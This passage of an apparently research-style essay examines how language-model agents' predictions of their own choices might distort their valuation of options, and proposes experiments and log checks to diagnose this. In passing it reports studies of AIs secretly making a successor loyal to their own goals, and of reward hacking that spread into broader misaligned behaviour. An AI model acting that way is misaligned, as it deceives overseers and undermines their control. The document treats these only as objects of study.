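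The agent's self-prediction changes the payoffs, but its estimates of the boxes are correct, so this isn't a five-and-ten failure. AIXI avoids the problem only because payoffs in its framework cannot depend on how much probability it assigns to its own choice. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the choice that the belief system rates best in every problem.

### Following a suggestion

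A language model that reads a prediction of its own choice might follow it as it would a suggestion, or stick to it to be consistent with what it has already written. The prediction might also change the model's estimate of what would happen if it chose the other option, and only this effect is a five-and-ten failure.

The most direct test would be to have a model predict its choice, leave the prediction in its context, and then measure both its estimates and its choice. Naphade and colleagues used separate prompts for predictions and choices, so their experiment can test whether predictions are accurate but not whether they influence choices. Other experiments have tested parts of the process.

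Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. They then made it choose immediately. They looked at 201 cases where the added move differed from the one the model had originally made:

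| Probability of the original move before the sentence | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. So a single line in the model's reasoning can change its move even when the model has nearly decided on another. But the line was a claim that the move was correct, not a prediction that the model would make it, so the model may have treated it as advice or as its own conclusion.

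Other results from the same study suggest that a model's actions can change without a change in its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about the current state of the grid, such as whether it had the key. The correctness of at least one answer changed in 14 cases, or 2.1%. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. None of the questions asked about the value of each move, so the model's estimated payoffs may still have changed.

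### Sticking to an earlier answer

Models tend to stay consistent with their past output, which includes any self-predictions they have written down. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was right for a city. The researchers then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. In most versions, they also added advice from a fictitious second model.

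The model changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was unjustified, because without advice the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden but far too high when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

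With only two options, more confidence in one means less confidence in the other, so this looks like the spoiled estimate described in premise 4. But Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability that the model would write "a" or "b", so that number reflects both the model's estimate of which answer is right and its tendency to repeat its earlier answer.

Another of their experiments shows that the model doesn't just copy its earlier answer. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, then asked again after showing it a first answer. It switched from the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when they had replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when they showed its real answer, which was right. Choosing between two bills in plain view is more like answering this easy question than guessing a latitude.

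An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this in 22 open models on 120 subjects. Armstrong put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a related question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In every model, removing one activation pattern, the same for all topics, eliminated at least 83% of the first answer's effect on the second. This suggests that the effect comes more from a general signal of having said yes or no than from a new belief about chess.

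Models also adjust their stated preferences to fit their choices. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options. Its later answers were spread across the ten options because it had not settled on one. Once it had stated a choice, its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations fitted the choice too. A model's explanation of why it rejected the $10, given after it has chosen, is therefore weak evidence of how it valued the $10 beforehand.

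The best evidence that a model's own choice can change its evaluations comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. The ratings moved strongly towards the essay's position. The gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin groups was 3.23 standard deviations when the researchers told the model which essay to write, and 4.18 when they told it that it could choose freely.

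Writing an essay to order could have shifted GPT-4o's opinion because it put so much one-sided text in view. That doesn't explain why the shift was larger when the model seemed free to choose, and differences in essay quality didn't explain it either. GPT-4o may have been imitating people, who show the same pattern in psychology experiments. The shift was in an opinion about a politician, and the researchers did not test whether it led the model to pass up a better option.

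### Repeating one's own errors

A record of past mistakes can make a language model more likely to err. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured whether the model added correctly in turn 100. They checked the addition against the total it had last given, so an earlier error did not automatically make the later step wrong.

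The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. Larger models handled long records better, but records full of errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the text in the most likely way, which after many errors is with another error. In effect, the model predicts that it will perform badly, and it does so because its prediction is also its output. Either a clean record or a bad one can perpetuate itself, much like the two self-consistent predictions about the bills.

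But the model isn't comparing options here, so it has no estimate of a better action to distort. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Showing a model only its most recent turns also reduced the effect.

Agents on more realistic tasks may have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. These figures are rough because it is hard to tell which steps were wrong, or whether an agent repeated a mistake because of its record or because it was still confused about the task.

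### Learning from descriptions of AI

A model's training text can also contain predictions about it, since much of that text describes how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what they read about AI. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. They recorded how often each model chose the misaligned action:

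| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than descriptions of badly behaved ones. Part of this effect lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on descriptions of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on descriptions of badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so the harmful prediction did not remain self-fulfilling.

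The documents described what the AI did and explained why it had rejected the other action. A model could therefore have learned what AIs do, or reasons for preferring one action, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Learning what AIs do leads directly to obedience or imitation, whereas learning the reasons could change the model's estimates of what each action would lead to.

A model may also learn what kind of AI it is from its own actions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Their model's misaligned behaviour spread beyond reward hacking, unless training documents had broken the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This is consistent with the model treating its own cheating as evidence about its character.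 Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on an accurate record of its behaviour can also change that behaviour.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) did test whether training changed beliefs as well as behaviour. Researchers trained models on the reactions of a person talking to a counsellor, written to fit a belief such as "I am worthless". The models still expressed the belief after returning to the assistant role. In most tests, training a model to think itself worthless rather than worthy made it 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to say it needed something. For other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points, so the content of the belief mattered.

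Such a belief could lower a model's estimate of what it would gain by asking for help, and a model that never asks would get no evidence that the estimate was wrong. That would come close to a five-and-ten failure, but the belief was about the model's worth, not about which action it would take. The model may also have asked for less for reasons other than lower estimates.

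## How to recognise a five-and-ten failure in a working agent

An agent can keep taking the worse of two options for many reasons. To diagnose a five-and-ten failure, an investigator has to show that the agent undervalues the better option because it expects to take the worse one. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests language models on the five-and-ten problem or measures how predicting their own choice changes their estimate of an option they reject.

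DTBench is the closest test of a model's reasoning. Its questions with right answers cover situations in which someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour, or in which the model deals with near-copies of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of these questions correctly; random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. But a model can reason correctly about an agent in such a situation and still choose badly when it is in that situation itself.

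*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how models rate options after choosing between them. The models credited the option they chose with more good features than the one they rejected. Further training on balanced examples removed most of this bias. A low rating that appears only after a choice can't have caused that choice, so a test for the five-and-ten failure has to record the model's estimates before it chooses.

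### Signs of the failure

The most direct sign is that the agent's estimate of the better option's value falls as it becomes more confident that it will reject that option, even though its information about the payoffs stays the same. This suggests the conditioning form of the problem. The drop can appear only when confidence is very high. In the malfunction example, an investigator who stopped at 90% confidence would see almost no drop.

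The agent's stated reason for the low estimate is another sign. "I won't take the ten, so taking it would bring nothing" repeats the mistake of the proof form. "I would take the ten only if something had gone wrong with me" is the reasoning of the conditioning form. An investigator can draw out the reason by asking the agent to suppose it has taken the ten and explain why. A healthy agent can answer that ten dollars is more than five, whereas an agent with the problem will look for a fault or a corrupted prompt.

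A literal spurious proof can arise only in an agent that acts on proofs it finds. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the agent in one version of the argument is hard-coded to search for a single arbitrary statement, when it should search for the action that pays most. Few language-model agents choose actions by searching for proofs. An agent that calls a theorem prover and acts on the output would be an exception, and any spurious proof it acted on would appear in the prover's records.

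If reversing the self-prediction reverses the choice, the agent has two self-consistent predictions. But an agent that does whatever it reads would also reverse its choice, so the reversal is evidence of a five-and-ten failure only if the estimate changes too.

Another sign is that more reasoning doesn't help. Extra time often lets an agent catch an arithmetic error, but an agent that conditions on its own action will reach the same low estimate every time, because each step of its calculation is correct. In the proof form, extra time can make things worse. This sign is weak, because extra reasoning also often fails to help agents that merely explore too little.

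Finally, the agent may stop rejecting an option after one forced trial of it, which suggests the learning form. Someone makes the agent take the ten, it receives $10, and it chooses the ten from then on. It may need several trials if the payoff varies or if it holds its low estimate very firmly. A forced trial may not help an agent with the conditioning form, because the agent can reason that taking the ten under orders doesn't show what taking it unprompted would mean.

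### An experiment

Suppose an investigator suspects an agent of a five-and-ten failure. The agent can take option A, which pays $5, or option B, which pays $10. It normally reads a log of its past choices and then takes A. During the experiment, the agent gets the same information sheet in every run, which lists both payoffs. According to the sheet, a software fault makes the agent take B in 5% of runs and destroys the payment in those runs.

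The fault makes conditioning and intervention give different answers at levels of confidence that an experiment can measure. Let c be the agent's confidence that it will take A. It then expects to take B with probability 1 − c, of which 0.05 comes from the fault. If it conditions on taking B, it values B at

10 × (1 − c − 0.05) / (1 − c) dollars.

If the agent intervenes, it values B at $10 × 0.95 = $9.50 whatever it expects to do, because the probability of the fault stays at its usual value.

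| Confidence in taking A | Value of B by conditioning | Value of B by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $8.75 | $9.50 |
| 80% | $7.50 | $9.50 |
| 90% | $5.00 | $9.50 |
| 94% | $1.67 | $9.50 |

The experiment has five steps:

1. Run several hundred fresh copies of the agent with its log, and record how often they take A. Suppose they do so in 94% of runs.
2. Start new runs in five groups, which differ only in what the agent reads about behaviour:
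   - a neutral sentence in place of the log
   - the log, with a request to forecast its own choice
   - a true statement that it takes A in 94% of runs
   - a reversed statement that it takes B in 94% of runs
   - a statement that another agent, with the same options and the same fault, takes A in 94% of runs
3. Copy each conversation just before the choice. Ask one copy what each option would pay, and let the other copy choose.
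4. In further copies, ask what the agent would get if it turned out to have taken B, and what it would get if someone else set its choice to B.
5. Repeat the experiment with other levels of confidence, with longer reasoning, and after one forced trial of B.

The neutral sentence provides a baseline, which Kumaran and colleagues needed because models sometimes change their answers due to random sampling or small changes in the prompt. Removing the log is also safer than telling the agent to ignore it, since the models that Christian and Mazor tested could not disregard information on request.

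Copying the conversation matters because an agent that has just written down an estimate may make a choice that matches it. People can't forget an estimate they have just given, but a model can make its choice in a copy of the conversation that doesn't include the estimate.

The investigator could adapt the prompt that Naphade and colleagues used to get the forecast, but would have to keep the forecast visible to the agent while it estimates and chooses. The experiment also supplies some forecasts because the agent's own may be poor. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for the smallest change to a case that would flip their own decision. Telling the models to predict their own response at each step hardly improved the results, and the predictions in their reasoning were often wrong.

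The two questions in step 4 separate conditioning from intervention. If an agent values B at $9.50 when someone else sets its choice, but at $1.67 when it turns out to have taken B, it understands the payoffs and is treating its own action as evidence. This is harmless if the agent uses the $9.50 figure to choose.

A further check is to ask separate copies of the agent how likely it is to take B, and how likely it is to take B and lose the payment. Answers of 6% and 5% imply that B is worth $1.67. If the agent's direct estimate of B's value is close to that, it probably reached it by conditioning. Cooper and colleagues use similar checks in another benchmark, which tests whether separate instances of a model give mutually consistent probabilities.

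A capable model can probably work out the $9.50 from the sheet, so passing this version would be only mildly reassuring. A harder version would leave out the fault and B's payoff, and give the agent a few mixed results from other agents that tried B. The agent would then have to explain for itself why it might take B, and that explanation could lead to the failure. It could also learn the payoff by trying B.

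The same experiment works on a model that normally takes B, except that the reversed statement is then the one that could trigger the failure. The investigator should also check how strongly the agent believes each statement, because an agent that dismisses the statement will pass even if it has the problem.

### Two possible results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show what two different agents might do, with 200 runs in each group.

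| What the agent reads | Agent 1: value of B | Agent 1: takes A | Agent 2: value of B | Agent 2: takes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | $9.20 | 8% | $9.20 | 8% |
| Log, then its own forecast | $2.60 | 88% | $9.10 | 85% |
| "You take A in 94% of runs" | $1.90 | 93% | $9.20 | 93% |
| "You take B in 94% of runs" | $9.40 | 6% | $9.30 | 6% |
| "Another agent takes A in 94% of runs" | $9.00 | 9% | $9.10 | 12% |

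Agent 1 has a five-and-ten failure. Its estimate of B falls from $9.20 to $1.90 when it reads that it will take A, although the sheet hasn't changed. The lower estimate is close to the $1.67 that conditioning gives. The estimate recovers when the prediction is reversed and barely moves when the prediction is about another agent.

Agent 2 does not have a five-and-ten failure, although it makes almost the same choices as Agent 1 and loses just as much money. It correctly values B at about $9 and takes A anyway, because it follows what it reads about itself. A record of the choices alone wouldn't distinguish the two agents, but they need different remedies. Agent 2 has to stop treating predictions as instructions, whereas Agent 1 needs a different way of valuing its options.

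### Agents that explore too little

A more ordinary explanation for why an agent keeps taking A is that it has not tried B enough to learn B's reward. Language models often have this problem. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-4 play five slot machines, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of 500-round games with a basic prompt, the model stopped playing the best machine early on and never went back.

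Later models explored too little as well. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons with unknown payoffs and 50 rounds to press them. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 65% of the buttons on average. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as a standard exploration algorithm. A forced trial therefore also fixes ordinary under-exploration, so an agent that improves after one has not necessarily had a five-and-ten failure.

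If reasoning fails to help, that doesn't prove much either. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on searches with traps, such as a branching path where some branches give high scores at first and then stop improving. With 36 queries on this task, GPT-5 scored 62% as high as a simple search rule written in a few lines of code. GPT-5 mini did worse with reasoning turned on than without it on all three tasks. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a comparison with people in which reasoning made models behave more like humans in simple slot-machine games, but the models still struggled to explore in more complex ones.

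The case that looks most like a five-and-ten failure from the outside comes from a chemistry study. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models chose which experiments to run, and published data supplied the results. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst, even with reasoning or a statistical tool. The study did not test whether the models expected to avoid this ligand, so it provides no evidence that self-prediction caused the avoidance.

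Akke and colleagues have a different explanation for the models' narrow choices in general. They call it "context-stickiness", the models' tendency to keep picking experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but on two of three measures, how much they said they wanted to explore was unrelated to how much they explored. Telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the list of past experiments and left the models only a statistical tool trained on it, the models explored much more.

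Removing the history would help an agent that sticks to whatever is in its prompt, but it would also help one with a five-and-ten failure, because the history records the agent's own choices as well as the results. To distinguish the two kinds of agent, an investigator could keep the history exactly as it is but attribute it to another agent. An agent that sticks to its prompt should behave as before, while one that was using the history to predict itself should value the rejected option more highly.

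### Other explanations

Training can give an agent a habit that doesn't depend on its estimates. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), reinforcement learning on specific tasks made a small model, Qwen3-4B, explore less when it was later free to look around. The share of key points it discovered fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Schmied and colleagues found a clearer gap between knowledge and action when they asked a 27-billion-parameter model to work out which button a standard exploration algorithm would press, and then to press it. Its working identified the right button 87% of the time, but even then it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the button that looked best among those it had already tried.

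A smaller version of the model, with 2 billion parameters, mostly copied whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action earned a low reward. In an agent that reads its own log, this copying could easily be mistaken for a five-and-ten failure. Unlike a five-and-ten failure, copying doesn't require the agent to have a low estimate of the other option.

An agent may also choose badly because it misreads the payoffs. In the slot-machine experiments, the only successful combination of model and prompt was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, let it reason before choosing and summarised each machine's average payout. When the prompt listed the raw results instead, GPT-4 neglected the best machine for the whole second half of the game in 12% of runs, compared with 3% with the summary. An investigator can test for misreading by asking the agent to restate the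 payoffs, or by giving it the averages. If that corrects the choice while the agent still predicts its own action, the self-prediction was not the problem.

One way to separate these explanations is to ask the agent what another agent would get by taking B. An agent with a five-and-ten failure should give a high estimate for the other agent and a low one for itself, because the low estimate depends on what it expects itself to choose.

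| Explanation | Value of B for itself | Value of B for another agent | Effect of reversing the self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten failure | Low | High | Changes the estimate and the choice |
| Too little exploration | Low or uncertain | Low or uncertain | Little |
| Habit from training | High | High | Little |
| Obedience to the prompt | High | High | Changes only the choice |
| Misread payoffs | Wrong | Wrong | Little |
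| Reluctance that is good evidence | Low | Low | May change both |

The table describes each problem separately, but a real agent may have several at once. The learning form of the five-and-ten failure may also be harder to spot this way, because an agent that has never seen anyone take B could apply its low estimate of B to other agents too.

### When reluctance is good evidence

An agent's reluctance to choose an option is good evidence against it when the option's outcomes shaped that reluctance. For example, an agent may have learned in training to avoid a certain database command because the command often destroyed data.

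Such an agent would show some of the signs of a five-and-ten failure. If it read that it normally uses the command, it might reasonably conclude that the command is safer than it thought, and use it. But reading the same thing about another agent with the same training should change its estimate of the command's safety about as much. If Agent 1's estimate in the last row of the invented results had also been around $2, that would have suggested it was treating past choices as evidence about B, whoever made them.

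In a laboratory, the investigator can rule out this explanation by inventing the options and tossing a coin to decide which one is better, because the agent's training can't have taught it the result of the toss. The investigator should also tell the agent that its earlier runs had only the information on the sheet, so it has no reason to think its past self knew better. With a deployed agent, the simplest check is to find out how good the avoided option is, from people who have used it or from a trial in a safe copy of the system. If the option is bad, the agent was right to avoid it.

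### What to look for in logs

Companies that run agents could start by looking for options that an agent almost never takes but that similar agents or people use successfully. They could then find passages where the agent estimates the outcome of such an option, and check whether it first mentions its own past or expected behaviour. The reasoning deserves a closer look if the agent writes "I have always declined requests like this, so accepting one would probably mean that I had misunderstood", but not if it writes "This request would take six hours and pay for two".

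Ordinary operations also produce natural experiments. An agent's memory may get wiped while its information about the options stays the same. If it then starts taking an option it had always avoided, its record of its own choices may have been the reason it avoided that option. An outage or a user's order may also force the agent to take the avoided option, and one can check the log to see whether the agent keeps taking it afterwards. Neither event is conclusive alone. The wiped memory may also have contained misleading results, and a forced trial helps any agent that explores too little.

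People can do this kind of reading by hand on a small scale. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and found that the agent had explored too little in 38 of them, often settling early on a poor strategy. It had lost track of useful information in 27, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite being told that they had failed. Some runs had more than one problem. To find five-and-ten failures, a reader would have to sort the 38 runs by whether the agent had merely not tried the better option or had rated it lower because it did not expect to take it.

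For larger collections, a second model can read the agent's reasoning. Akke and colleagues used one on 13,484 passages to estimate how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination. These estimated beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the experiments the agents then chose. A model could similarly record the agent's forecast of its own choice and its estimate of each option, and test whether the estimates fall as the forecasts become more confident.

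If an agent's logs contain repeated estimates, they can also be checked for drift. A rational agent can't predict whether new evidence will raise or lower an estimate, because if it could, it would already have changed the estimate. So if estimates of an avoided option drift downwards across many logs with no news about its payoff, the agent is updating incorrectly. But Akke and colleagues showed that errors in measuring beliefs can make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, so the analysis has to correct for those errors.

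### Why written reasoning may not show the cause

A model's written reasoning can leave out the self-prediction that affected its choice. The probe experiments suggest that a low estimate of B could form before the model writes anything. The model might then give an ordinary reason for avoiding B, such as cost or risk, and nothing in the log would look unusual.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may write "I wouldn't take that option anyway" after it has in effect already rejected the option for another reason. Models adjust their explanations to fit their choices, so the sentence could be a result of the low estimate rather than its cause.

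An investigator can test whether a self-prediction affected the model's estimate of B by deleting the sentence and letting the model continue from that point many times, then doing the same with a neutral sentence in its place. If the estimate rises only when the self-prediction is gone, the sentence was probably part of the cause. If nothing changes, the written prediction had no effect, but the same expectation could still be encoded in the model's activations. Supplying the opposite prediction also tests for this hidden expectation, provided the model treats the new prediction as true.
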